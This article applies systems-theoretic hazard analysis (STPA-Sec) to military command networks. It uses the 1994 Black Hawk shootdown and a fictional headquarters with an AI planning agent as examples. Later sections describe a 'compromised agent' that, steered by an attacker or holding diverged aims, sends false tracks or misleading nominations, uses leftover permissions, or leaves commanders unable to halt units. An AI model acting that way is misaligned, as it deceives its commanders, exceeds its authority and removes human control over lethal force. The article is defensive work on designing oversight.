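# Systems-theoretic hazard analysis of unsafe control actions in military command networks

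## Background: military command as a system of control

Systems-theoretic hazard analysis is a method for identifying, before anything goes wrong, which orders within an organisation or machine would be dangerous and in what circumstances. The analyst models the system as a set of controllers, each of which directs something and receives feedback from it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method to prevent accidents. Its standard form, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps that work back from the losses people want to avoid to their possible causes. Leveson and William Young, a US Air Force officer, later adapted it to deliberate disruption under the name STPA-Sec, and defence organisations have used it since the 2010s. The method suits military command networks because they mostly pass orders down and reports up.

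STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson (2011) set out at length in *Engineering a Safer World*. STAMP holds that accidents happen because nobody enforced a constraint. A constraint is a condition the system must meet to stay out of a hazard, and a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, in which moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and the tank bursts. They try to prevent it with a better tank or a barrier somewhere along the chain. In STAMP, a broken part is one reason a constraint may go unenforced, but this can also happen when every part is in working order.

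The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives several such cases. In one, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as instructed. The weapons software was designed to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. In another case, a car rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When some of the cars were carried on a ferry, the device worked as intended and disabled them, so they could not be driven off at the other end.

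Leveson and Thomas would put the fault in the engineering of the whole system, though one could also call the missile software a faulty component because its requirement was bad. The difference matters mostly for where one looks for faults. Checking components one at a time works if each behaves the same in the system as it does alone and no feedback loops connect them. Tested on its own, the missile software would have chosen the best-placed missile and passed.

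A controller is a person, unit or program that directs something else. Its commands are called control actions, and the information it receives about the thing it directs is called feedback. The controller uses feedback to update its process model, which consists of a person's or unit's beliefs about the state of that thing, or a program's stored values for it. The control structure is a map of which controllers issue which control actions to which components, and what feedback returns.

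Most problems come from the process model. Leveson gives the example of accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and their panel showed that it had moved when it had not. The designers had wired the indicator to show only that power had reached the valve, so the operators made reasonable decisions based on a false picture of the plant. A process model can also be wrong from the start, or become wrong because the controller misreads good feedback or receives it too late.

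The military uses the word "control" in a somewhat different sense from engineers. NATO's definition, which appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025), is the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, including responsibility for carrying out orders. This describes the downward half of the control loop. The same document covers the upward half in its list of what commanders need from a command system, including shared awareness and a way to assess progress. Control in the engineering sense requires both halves, so a commander with full authority but a wrong picture of the situation has little control.

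### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

Leveson's longest worked example is a friendly-fire accident over northern Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from the area to protect Kurdish refugees. US Air Force fighters from Incirlik in Turkey patrolled the no-fly zone, while US Army Black Hawk helicopters based at Diyarbakir carried people and supplies to the Kurdish towns. On April 14, 1994, in clear weather, the pilots of two F-15 fighters mistook two Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard.

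An AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew directs other aircraft, was on duty at the time. Its crew knew that the Black Hawks were in the area, but the F-15 pilots did not, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), in which Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, reviewed the Air Force investigation.

The president and the secretary of defense sent orders for the operation through the US commander in Europe to the commander of a Combined Task Force at Incirlik. Under that commander, an air component ran the fighters and the AWACS through a mission director on the ground and an officer aboard the AWACS called the Airborne Command Element. An Army coordination center ran the Black Hawks. Formally, the air component also had tactical control of the helicopters inside the zone, so two headquarters shared them, and the lowest commander over both headquarters was far above the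 aircrews in the chain of command.

Everyone understood the constraint that no coalition aircraft may fire on another. To enforce it, the rules of engagement required fighter pilots to make a visual identification and to report any unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element. Commanders wanted these rules to slow encounters so that someone with more information could intervene. The table, drawn from Leveson's analysis, shows what happened to that plan at each level.

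| Controller | Directed | Believed | Feedback that did not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force commander | Air component and Army center | The AWACS crew followed the helicopters, and all fighter squadrons had their flight times | Word that the crew did not use the helicopters' route codes, or that the F-15 squadron lacked the times |
| Airborne Command Element | Fighters in combat | The helicopters had landed; the pilots would ask before firing | A request from the pilots; an identification from the AWACS crew |
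| En-route controller (AWACS) | Helicopters, by radio | The helicopters were near the edge of the zone | Steady radar returns from the mountains |
| No-fly-zone controller (AWACS) | Aircraft inside the zone | Only the fighters were there | A handoff of the helicopters from the en-route controller |
| F-15 lead pilot | His aircraft and his wingman | No friendly aircraft had entered before him | A warning from the AWACS; a friendly electronic reply; his wingman's uncertainty |
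| Black Hawk pilots | Their own helicopters | The AWACS crew was tracking them | The fighters' radio traffic |

Information can reach the top of a command structure without reaching the people who need it, as happened with the flight plan. On April 12 the Army center asked permission to fly beyond its usual area, to the towns of Irbil and Salah ad Din. The task force commander approved the request the next day, but nobody told the air component's schedulers. The last staff officer who seems to have coordinated helicopter flights with them had left in January. An F-16 squadron knew the helicopters' times because its staff collected them from the office that held them, but the F-15 squadron across the street did not collect them. The commander flew with the F-16 squadron and often rode in the Black Hawks, where he heard the pilots report their route to the AWACS, so everything he saw firsthand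 led him to believe that the arrangement worked.

AWACS crews were supposed to hand helicopters over to the controller responsible for the zone, but they had stopped doing so because helicopters usually flew only a few miles into it. This was efficient, and harmless as long as the helicopters stayed near the border. On April 14 the helicopters flew deep into the zone. The pilots gave their destination as "Lima", a code for Irbil, but the en-route controller did not know what it meant. When the mountains hid the helicopters from radar, the surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to mark their last known position. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after sixty seconds.

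When the F-15s arrived, the lead pilot found slow, low-flying aircraft on his radar, queried them electronically and got no usable friendly reply. He reported the contact to the AWACS twice. The controllers first answered that they had nothing there, then that they had radar returns there, but they did not tell him either time that the returns might be friendly. He made one identification pass at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to the side of the aircraft. Test pilots who later repeated the pass could not identify a Black Hawk or see any of the six American flags painted on it. The lead pilot reported two Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", but later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters.

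The pilots fired their missiles seven minutes after first radar contact. The Airborne Command Element heard some of the radio calls and had the authority to stop the attack, but he waited for the pilots to ask him, as the rules required. When the lead pilot said he was "engaged", the officer thought this meant the pilot was going down for a look.

A component may well have failed that morning, so this is not a pure case of an accident without a component failure. Leveson concludes that all the equipment worked as intended except perhaps the electronic identification system, and investigators never explained why its most secure mode gave no steady reply. The Black Hawks were also transmitting the wrong code on another mode, and for at least two years the Army had received a version of the daily orders that omitted the right one. But GAO rejected the investigation board president's conclusion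 that the wrong code accounted for the missing reply. Equipment tests could not have revealed that the air component had no way of learning about an approved flight, or that a controller aboard the AWACS had never been given control of two helicopters in his own airspace.

Officials of the operation offered a rival explanation. They told GAO that the F-15 pilots failed to contact the Airborne Command Element because of poor mission discipline, and that they saw no reason for the pilots' hurry. About a week earlier, after F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an intercept, the air component had reminded them of their duty to report. Leveson includes all this and treats mission discipline as another constraint that the higher levels failed to enforce. That is reasonable, but a theory that can explain any act of disobedience as a failure of management is hard to disprove.

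Hindsight is the bigger problem. Investigators identified 130 factors in this accident and filled twenty-one volumes, and Leveson also had two books on the shootdown. Fitting a control structure to all that material shows that the concepts can describe the event, but not that an analyst working in 1993 would have picked out the gaps that mattered. Some of the evidence was available at the time. According to one of those books, helicopter pilots complained in October 1993 that coalition fighters kept locking their radars onto them, and asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but they got new radios only after the shootdown.

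The military also put Black Hawk flight times into the daily orders, had AWACS controllers broadcast helicopter positions to everyone in the zone, and required helicopter crews to confirm radio contact at least every twenty minutes. Apart from the radios, the repairs added feedback paths and constraints without replacing any parts. Air forces still face this hazard. On March 2, 2026, Kuwait mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es during an Iranian air attack; all six crew members ejected safely (Magdy, 2026, *U.S. says Kuwait mistakenly downed 3 American jets during Iranian attacks*).

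### Starting from flaws instead

Much security work is vulnerability-centric, meaning that an analyst starts from known or suspected flaws in components and asks how an attacker could exploit them. The analyst lists the machines and programs in a network, compares their versions with published flaws, and tests for weak credentials or for inputs that could inject instructions into a language model. The analyst then ranks the findings by how easily an attacker could use them and how much harm would follow, and the owners fix the worst. The great merit of this approach is that each finding is concrete, so somebody can patch it and check that the patch holds. The drawback, at least in principle, is that a list of component flaws has no obvious place for a harmful order that is valid, comes from an authorised sender and travels over a sound channel. In practice, the contrast with hazard analysis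 is less stark, because a good analyst will follow an exploit through to its effects on the mission. Leveson and Thomas argue against taking systems apart to analyse them, but their argument is about accidental failures, not attackers, so it does not settle the matter.

### AI agents in the chain of command

The choice between these two approaches matters more when some controllers are AI agents, meaning AI systems that act through other software toward a goal. In a command network, such an agent could draft plans, nominate targets for attack, or retask sensors, for instance by redirecting a surveillance drone. Each task puts the agent in a different place in the control structure. For example, an agent that drafts plans advises a controller, while one that retasks drones is itself a controller.

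The UK Ministry of Defence considers its existing command and control inadequate for the force it wants, and says the replacement must have five attributes, one of which is being "artificial intelligence-enabled". It expects AI-augmented analysis to speed up understanding of a battlefield, and cheap drones and precision weapons to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. It also lists new methods of attack as one of three challenges that command systems must meet.

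All of this comes from government announcements. The ministry wrote the document to guide development until about 2030. It describes what command systems must become, and is not evidence that anyone has tested a planning agent, let alone fielded one. Nor does it show whether any armed force already lets an agent retask a drone without asking a person. The analysis can proceed without knowing this, because engineers can apply STPA to a design before anyone builds it, when it is still easy to change who may command what.

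The example used from here on is fictional, and its numbers are illustrative. A headquarters has 36 units: 12 surveillance drones, 10 supply convoys, 8 strike aircraft and 6 missile launchers. It also has one AI planning agent. The agent can retask drones and reroute convoys on its own. It can nominate targets for the strike aircraft, but an officer must approve each one. It has no authority over the launchers, which take orders only from the fires cell, the staff section in charge of them. However, the agent supplies that cell with target tracks, which are running estimates of what and where the targets are.

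A compromised agent is an AI agent whose outputs no longer serve its commanders, because an attacker steers it or because its own aims have diverged from theirs. The two causes call for different defenses. A convoy that receives an order from such an agent cannot tell which cause is at work, or that anything is wrong, because the order comes from the usual sender, in the usual format, over a working link. The people aboard the AWACS in 1994 were trying to do their jobs correctly, whereas a compromised agent might send a false report when it would do the most harm.

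Tasking reach is the set of units that a compromised agent could cause to act, grouped by whether it could do so on its own, with a person's approval, or only through what it reports. In the example network, the agent could task the drones and convoys on its own and the strike aircraft with an officer's approval. It could cause the launchers to act only through the tracks it reports.

The shootdown gives some reason to take seriously the seemingly weaker ways an agent can influence action, such as supplying information or nominating targets for approval. No AWACS controller ordered the F-15s to fire, but the controllers gave the pilots a picture that omitted the helicopters, and the pilots shot them down. An agent that mislabelled a track could mislead the fires cell in much the same way. Approval can also be a weak check. The wingman, who was supposed to confirm what his leader had seen,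 later told investigators, "I expected to see Hinds based on the call my flight leader had made." Expectation could similarly influence an officer who approves target nominations from an agent that has been right a hundred times.

Listing flaws may show the agent's reach over the drones and convoys about as well as modelling commands does, since an ordinary audit of the agent's permissions would reveal that it can task them. The strike aircraft are a harder test, because the permissions record that an officer must approve but not what information the officer has to go on. The launchers are harder still, because the agent has no permission to command them and the track feed that connects it to them may contain no flaw.

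## Stating the mission, the losses and the hazards

In the first step of STPA-Sec, the people responsible for the mission write down the outcomes they will not accept. The analyst then works back from those outcomes to the system states that could cause them. Security work usually starts by naming attackers or inspecting components, which STPA-Sec leaves until later. In the example network, the early analysis therefore doesn't mention the planning agent, even though the agent is the reason for doing the analysis.

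William Young was presenting the idea at MIT by late 2012. In *Cyber mission assurance using STPA*, a poster funded by the US Office of Naval Research, Young (2012) asked how a force could complete a campaign when its systems were working badly. He objected that existing practice stopped at the tactical level and ignored both the design of the campaign and the properties that emerge only when parts interact. A year later, in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) presented STPA-Sec as an addition to ordinary security methods. They argued that security and safety specialists share the problem of preventing losses. They also focused on the structure that let the system get into a state a threat could exploit, rather than on the threat itself, which is the immediate cause of a loss.

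The main reason to start from the mission and its unacceptable losses, rather than from possible threats, is that defenders know much more about their own mission than about an attacker. They mostly have to guess at an attacker's motives, skills and targets, and a defence tuned to the wrong attacker may fail against a cruder one who exploits a sloppy procedure. Defenders can also change their own system, and the list of unacceptable losses is short, whereas a list of possible threats has no obvious end.

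A safeguard that keeps the system out of a hazardous state may work regardless of the cause. The F-15 pilots of 1994 might still have fired if enemy deception rather than poor coordination had given them the same false picture. Such safeguards suit the problem of a compromised agent because a headquarters may not find out in time what compromised it.

Intent still matters later in the analysis, because an attacker can make three safeguards fail together, which would rarely happen by chance. STPA-Sec is the same as STPA until the last step, when the analyst looks for the causes of unsafe commands and includes deliberate acts among them. Leveson (2020) later proposed one definition to cover both safety and security, and argued that security work should look beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out.

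### The mission in one sentence

An analyst can state the mission in a sentence with a fixed pattern: a system to do something, by means of some activity, in order to achieve some purpose. *STPA-Sec Analysis for DevSecOps Reference Design* (Feighery, Reule and colleagues, 2021) applies this pattern to a US Department of Defense scheme for building software. Its mission statement, in short, describes a system to develop secure software, by means of continuous integration and delivery, in order to provide secure operational software. The purpose mostly repeats the function, so the statement gives little help in deciding which failures matter. Stating what the forces need the software for would have helped more.

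The mission statement for the example network could read: "a system to find enemy forces, supply friendly ones and strike approved targets, by tasking drones, convoys, aircraft and missile launchers from one headquarters, in order to stop an enemy advance across a sector." The mission fails if the enemy breaks through, even if the strike aircraft hit every target on their list.

The mission statement deliberately leaves out the AI agent. Staff officers could do the same planning more slowly, and if the agent were part of the mission, removing one of the agent's powers would look like damage to the mission.

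Two military studies began at this early stage. Span (2018) analyzed a notional system in *Conceptual Systems Security Analysis Aerial Refueling Case Study*. Chin, Brooks and colleagues (2018) used STPA-Sec to derive and check the concept of operations for a drone's payload controller before specifying its access rules.

### From losses to constraints

A loss is any outcome that a stakeholder will not accept. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each values, and turning each value into a loss. The same list can include losses of safety, security and usefulness. For a US defence access barrier, Thomas's *STPA Exercise* lists injury or death, damage to a vehicle or the barrier, unauthorised access, and refusing entry to an authorised person.

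In the example, the commander values the mission, troops and civilians value their lives, and the government wants to decide for itself how far the war goes. That gives three losses:

- **L-1:** Friendly troops or civilians die or suffer injury.
- **L-2:** The mission fails.
- **L-3:** The conflict escalates without an order from anyone entitled to give one.

L-1 may look odd because an armed force expects casualties, and enemy fire could cause this loss however well the headquarters performs. L-1 is still allowed because a loss can depend on things outside the designers' control, whereas a hazard must be something they can control. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers cannot control the wind or perhaps the location of the nearest city, but can control whether the plant releases radioactive material.

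A hazard must also describe the system as a whole and be a state that nobody ever wants. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly, and "launchers loaded and ready" is not one because the headquarters needs them ready.

The table gives four hazards for the example network, the losses each could lead to, and the constraint the analyst gets by inverting it.

| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
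|---|---|---|
| H-1: The force aims weapons at people or objects that are not valid military targets | L-1, L-2, L-3 | C-1: The force must aim weapons only at valid military targets |
| H-2: Friendly units lack the supplies, protection or warning they need | L-1, L-2 | C-2: Friendly units must have the supplies, protection and warning they need |
| H-3: Units move or fire outside the limits that higher command has set | L-1, L-3 | C-3: Units must move and fire only within those limits |
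| H-4: Commanders cannot halt or redirect a unit in time to prevent harm | L-1, L-2, L-3 | C-4: Commanders must be able to halt or redirect any unit in time to prevent harm |

Suppose an unarmed drone strays across a neutral country's border, which is hazard H-3. This usually causes no loss. In the worst case, the neutral country mistakes the drone for the start of an attack and responds with force, which is loss L-3. An analyst who looked only at armed units would miss this scenario.

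The constraints also need to be read together. A headquarters could satisfy C-1 by never firing, but it would then breach C-2, because protection includes fire support for troops under attack. The table does not show which constraint takes priority when two conflict. Leveson and Thomas suggest that stakeholders rank the losses. Every later result refers back to a loss, so the ranking also applies to the results.

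These cross-references are tedious to maintain, but they also help expose gaps, since a loss with no linked hazard probably means the analyst has missed something. An officer who objects to a limit on the agent can trace the limit back to the deaths or the escalation it should prevent. In a larger analysis, a modelling tool can hold the links, as in OMG's *STPA-Sec* example for a vehicle headlamp.

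People make mistakes when inverting hazards into constraints, even though the step seems mechanical. Feighery and colleagues identify a hazard in which software "gets incorrectly passed through the pipeline", but their matching constraint requires the system to enforce processes that allow software through. It doesn't require that software be passed correctly, so a pipeline that let everything through could comply. Another of their constraints calls for redundancy to reduce the probability of losing access, which picks a solution too early and sets no testable limit. The team did list producing "actual, meaningful requirements" as future work.

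Another kind of constraint covers what must happen once the system is in a hazard. In aviation, for instance, if two aircraft get too close, someone or something must detect this and prevent a collision. Similarly, for H-3, if a unit goes outside its limits, someone able to recall it must find out in time to do so. The constraint does not specify whether the warning comes from a map display, an automatic alarm or a sergeant with a radio.

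None of the three losses in the example concerns secrecy. An agent that copied convoy schedules to the enemy would endanger the convoys without giving a bad order. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) found in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* that STPA-Sec can overlook leaks that cause no safety hazard.

Adding a fourth loss might not fix this. Their own analysis, of a three-metre model of an autonomous ship, included "loss of information" among its losses from the start, but they found five more threats, mostly missing encryption, when they later drew a diagram of how data moved around the boat. This was only one team and one boat, and a second look often turns up more. Still, it is plausible, as they argue, that an analyst who follows control loops has little reason to examine data that plays no part in control. The example leaves out secrecy because it concerns which units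 an agent could cause to act. Leveson and Thomas advise recording such exclusions so that nobody later mistakes them for oversights.

### Where the system ends

The analyst decides where the system ends, and Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts its designers have some control over. In the example, the system therefore includes the commander and staff, the agent, the officer who approves strikes, the fires cell and all 36 units. The enemy, the weather and the civilians in the sector are outside it.

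It is less clear whether higher command belongs inside the system boundary. The headquarters cannot redesign its own superiors, so the example treats them as outside the system and their orders as inputs. But the 1994 shootdown over Iraq shows the risk of a narrow boundary. An analyst who had drawn it around the fighters and the AWACS would have left out the Army's coordination center and treated the Black Hawks as part of the environment, along with the mountains. Much of what went wrong involved coordination between the two headquarters. If the people inside the boundary cannot enforce a constraint, the analyst should redo the step for a commander who can.

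Allied forces can be split in a similar way. The headquarters cannot give orders to an allied battalion in the next valley, but it can decide whether to share its own convoys' positions with the battalion and whether to check the battalion's positions before a strike. The exchange of positions therefore belongs inside the boundary, even though the battalion does not. Similarly, the engineers at the company that supplies the agent are outside the boundary, but the headquarters' decision to accept or refuse an update is inside it.

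A wide boundary has drawbacks too. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to AI coding agents inside a generic frontier AI company and drew the boundary around the company. They treated society as a higher-level stakeholder affected by the company's outputs. They reasoned that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to yield usable requirements. By that reasoning, escalation might belong in a separate analysis for the government. The example includes escalation because officers at the headquarters can help prevent it, for instance by keeping drones on the right side of a border.

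Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different boundaries and find different hazards. They see this as normal for such methods, which still rely on the analyst's judgements but make them open to audit. Others can audit those judgements only if the analyst writes down the reasons for them.

### Is losing human command a loss or a hazard?

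H-4 treats the loss of human command as a hazard, though there is a case for calling it a loss. Carlucci and colleagues' definition of loss of control describes a hazard: a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI systems' changes in time to prevent serious harm. But their list of losses also includes the loss of human agency or control over the company's infrastructure or code. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes both the more common view, that losing control is dangerous because of what may follow, and the view that it is a harm even if nothing follows.

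One way to decide whether a lack of human control is a hazard or a loss is to imagine that the agent rerouted convoys for a whole day while no officer could overrule it, and that every convoy arrived safely. Stakeholders who would call this a near miss are treating the lack of control as a hazard. Those who would call it unacceptable in itself, perhaps because they think only people should hold command in war, are treating it as a loss.

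Whether losing command counts as a loss or a hazard affects the analysis. If it is a loss, good results cannot make up for it, and the analyst has to look for the states that come before it. For example, the staff might have stopped planning routes and no longer be able to take over from the agent. If it is a hazard, someone may argue that an agent with a good record makes it harmless. Worst-case reasoning is a fair reply, since commanders who cannot halt a unit depend on the agent being right every time.

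The example uses the hazard version because it is easier to test. An officer either can or cannot stop a convoy in time. This version also allows delegation, because the agent can be designed to reroute convoys alone without putting the force in H-4, so long as a commander can still overrule it. H-4 is defensible as a hazard because it describes the whole force without attributing the problem to any component. There is some merit, though, in calling it a cause of the other three hazards, because a unit that nobody can stop does harm only if it is on a harmful course.

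### Two common errors

"An attacker takes over the planning agent" is a cause, though people worried about AI will be tempted to list it as a hazard. It covers only one component and one way for it to go wrong, so the later steps would leave out an agent whose own aims have diverged and a loyal agent working from false reports. It also omits what the force would do as a result. To find the hazard, the analyst can ask what state the takeover could put the force in. If the answer is that launchers aim at a friendly column, the hazard is H-1, and the takeover belongs in the last step with the other causes.

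The other error is to list a component failure as a loss, as in "loss of the drone data link". Engineers do speak of losing a link, but no stakeholder values the link for its own sake. If it fails, the headquarters may not see an ambush on a supply road, and troops in a convoy there may die. The deaths are the loss (L-1), the missing warning is the hazard (H-2), and the failed link is one possible cause. An analyst who stopped at the link might add a second one and consider the problem solved, but the convoy would be in just as much danger if both links worked and the agent had sent the drone elsewhere.

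## Drawing who can command what

In the second step of STPA, the analyst draws the control structure. Those with more authority are placed higher on the page, so command arrows point down and feedback arrows point up. An arrow means only that the network has a way to send that order or report. The receiver may still disobey the order, and the report may never arrive.

The analyst starts from the constraints identified in the first step. Under C-4, for instance, someone must be responsible for stopping a convoy that is driving into danger, and in the example network this is the commander's staff. They need a control action, "halt or redirect convoy". They also need to know where the convoy is, where it is heading, what lies ahead and whether anyone has just changed its route. Those four items make up their process model, and each needs a source. The crews can report their position by radio,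 but only the planning agent has a record of the routes it has just changed, so the analyst adds a feedback link that carries a log of the agent's orders to the staff.

Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a fault. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers without the feedback they need, feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it, and pairs of controllers who can send conflicting commands to the same component without noticing.

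In an existing headquarters, much of the information about who can command what is already on paper. Operation orders set out which unit answers to which commander. Delegations of authority, often short letters or directives, name who may approve what and under which conditions. Interface specifications list the messages one program can send another, and user manuals show what an operator can order from a console and what appears on the screen. The gaps tend to be between these documents, especially when a network joins parts that were first developed independently. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) assessed such a network, the US missile defence system.

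Practice can also differ from the documents, as it did with the AWACS handovers in 1994. The analyst has to ask the console operators what they do, and mark on the drawing where their practice differs from the orders.

### Why a network diagram is not enough

The control structure has to be drawn separately from the computer network diagram that most headquarters already have, because that diagram shows what is connected rather than who can command what. The planning agent and the missile launchers might be only two steps apart on the network diagram, because both connect to the fires cell's computers, yet the agent cannot order a launch. The network diagram also omits an officer who stops a convoy by shouting at the driver. An order to a drone may pass through a console, an encoder, a network switch, a radio and a satellite, but the control structure shows this path as one arrow, because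 only the person or program that chose the order made a decision.

A data-flow diagram is closer, since it shows what information goes where. But it draws orders and reports as the same kind of arrow, so a reader cannot tell which end is in charge. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI agents get permission to use other software, warns against this confusion and keeps two separate graphs. One shows who holds authority and who passed it on, and the other shows where information came from and where it can flow. An email inbox appears in both, because the agent has authority to read it and an attacker can write to it. Similarly, the agent directs a surveillance drone, but the enemy can influence what the drone sees, for example by parking decoys in a field.

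### Connection, permission, authority and influence

An agent can be related to a unit in four ways that are easy to confuse. The agent is connected to the unit if signals can pass between them. It has technical permission if the software will accept the agent's order, and formal authority if a commander has entitled it to give the order. It has influence through information if someone's decision about the unit depends on what the agent reports.

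The agent in the example has all four relations with the drones and convoys. It has a connection to the strike aircraft through the approving officer's computer and permission to file nominations, but no permission or authority to order a strike. It also influences the officer. It has only an indirect connection to the launchers and influence over the fires cell.

The commands a controller is able to send often differ from those it is authorised to send. Suppose a technician let the agent's account send launch orders during a test and forgot to undo the change. The commander's directive would still forbid the agent to launch anything, but that would restrain only an agent that followed its instructions, not a compromised one. The analyst should draw the link for launch orders and note that nobody authorised it. A commander may also have the authority to halt a drone but no way to do it from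 the console, which puts the force in hazard H-4.

An agent can also have authority in general but not for a particular request. If a supply clerk asks the agent to move a drone, the system will accept the agent's credentials even though the clerk has no authority over drones. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking each action against the authority of the person behind it, instead of trusting whoever holds a valid credential.

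*Bounded Agents* (2026), which proposes restricting what agents can delegate to one another, acknowledges that such checks limit an agent's authority but do not ensure that each authorised action is the right one. For example, an agent with permission to reroute convoys can still send one into an ambush.

Influence is the hardest relation to find in the documents, because nobody issues a directive granting it. Galey (2026) argues in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* that US Air Force command and control must deliberately separate information from decision authority, because adversaries aim to disrupt communications and decision-making. Influence may be spreading, because more officers will act on reports from sources they do not command if information travels more widely than authority.

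### Why a recommendation counts as feedback

It is better to put the officer above an agent that nominates targets. A newcomer might draw an arrow from the agent down to the aircraft, because the nomination seems to set the strike in motion. With the officer above the agent, the nomination goes up as feedback, and the officer's approval or refusal comes down as a control action. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Army, uses this arrangement. Automation proposes a course of action for several drones, and a human operator approves or denies it. Such designs are appealing because early research cited in the study found that one person could directly control only four or five aircraft but could supervise about twelve.

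Drawing it this way means the analyst has to ask what the officer believes about the target and where that belief came from. Johnson and colleagues found, for instance, that the automation might revise its proposal so often that the operator never finished reviewing one. An arrow straight from the automation to the drones would have left out the operator and hidden this problem.

Nominations that officers approve 99 times in 100 may work like orders, whatever their label on the diagram. That is a reason to examine the approval, which analysts can do only if the diagram includes the officer. According to Leveson and Thomas, mistaking a command for feedback seldom spoils the results, since problems missed in one step tend to turn up in the next.

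The label matters more when someone wants to count the units an agent could task on its own. A useful test is what happens if the officer does nothing. If the strike does not go ahead, the officer is in control and the nomination is feedback. If it goes ahead unless the officer objects within two minutes, the agent is ordering the strike and the officer has only a veto, so the arrow should run from the agent to the aircraft.

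### How much detail to show

Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a few large boxes and splitting them later. An analysis can begin with one controller, one control action and something to control, but it is hard to know when to stop splitting the boxes.

According to a glossary from the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, the starting level of detail depends on the system under analysis and its losses. The diagram should show that system, or its main functions, as separate elements. In the example, a box marked "headquarters" would be too coarse because it would not show the agent separately. One box is enough for the twelve drones as long as the same controllers can give all of them the same orders. If three belonged to another unit that could recall them, those three would need their own box.

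The agent is harder to draw. It plans convoy routes, tasks drones, nominates targets and produces tracks, and these could be four programs with separate credentials. In that case, one box would exaggerate what an attacker gains by taking over the tracking program. But if all four programs run on the same underlying model, four boxes would make them look independent when a flaw in the model could affect them all. The example uses one box, which is the more cautious choice.

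### The example network, link by link

The table gives the control structure of the fictional headquarters. The strike officer is the officer who approves nominations.

| Link | From | To | Control actions | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher command (outside the system) | Commander and staff | Set the mission and the limits on movement and fire | Progress reports |
| 2 | Commander and staff | Planning agent | Set priorities; grant or withdraw powers; cancel orders | Log of the agent's orders; proposed plans |
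| 3 | Commander and staff | 12 drones and 10 convoys | Halt or redirect | Positions |
| 4 | Commander and staff | Strike officer and fires cell | Set rules for strikes and launches; order a halt | Reports of strikes and launches |
| 5 | Planning agent | 12 drones | Retask | Positions, fuel, images |
| 6 | Planning agent | 10 convoys | Reroute | Positions, loads, road conditions |
| 7 | Strike officer | Planning agent | Approve or refuse a nomination | Nominated targets, with images the agent has selected |
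| 8 | Strike officer | 8 strike aircraft | Order or cancel a strike | Aircrew reports |
| 9 | Fires cell | 6 missile launchers | Aim, fire or cease fire | Launcher status |
| 10 | Planning agent | Fires cell | None; the agent sends target tracks | Nothing |
| 11 | Commander and staff | Allied battalion (outside the system) | None; the staff send convoy positions | The battalion's positions |

Links 10 and 11 carry information other than commands and feedback, because neither end directs the other. STPA allows a third kind of arrow for this information.

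Everything the fires cell knows about a target arrives by link 10. Link 9 carries only the launcher's readiness, so the cell can't use it to check that the launcher is pointing at the enemy. The strike officer is slightly better off, because an aircrew may see that something is wrong with a target before attacking it. Until then, the officer has only the information the agent selected. Link 10 also has no return path, so if a launcher crew found that a track was wrong, the agent would go on using it. A data-flow diagram would also show the track feed, but would give no particular reason to worry about it more than about the fuel-level feed.

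### When two controllers share a unit

Links 3, 5 and 6 give the staff and the agent command of the same 22 units. STPA normally examines one controller at a time, which works less well here. Suppose a convoy is about to use a road that a drone should be watching. If one controller doesn't send a drone, no harm follows if the other does, but the convoy is in danger if neither sends one, perhaps because each expects the other to. An analyst can account for this by including the other controller's behaviour in the context of each command, but has to think of doing so.

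Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) set out to make this more systematic in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*. They describe relations between controllers along seven dimensions:

- whether the controllers are people or machines
- whether one supervises the other
- whether their intent is cooperative or adversarial
- how widely they are connected
- how they exchange information
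- whether their roles are fixed
- whether engineers designed them together or they first meet in the field

A compromised agent would change position on the third dimension, intent, while every link in the table stayed the same.

They also define nine dynamics, or ways in which controllers work together. The examples in the table come from the fictional network.

| Dynamic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
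| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their process models consistent | The staff and the agent agree on which roads are open |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers arrange matters directly with each other | The strike officer and fires cell agree who will attack a target |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller supplies part of another's loop | The agent supplies tracks to the fires cell |
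| Shared authority | Several controllers may direct the same thing | The staff and the agent can both move a drone |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands control to another | The staff take a drone back from the agent |
| Dynamic authority | What a controller may order changes | The agent loses its power over convoys at night |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who supervises whom changes | The strike officer becomes acting commander |
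| Dynamic membership | Controllers or units join and leave | A convoy arrives from another headquarters |
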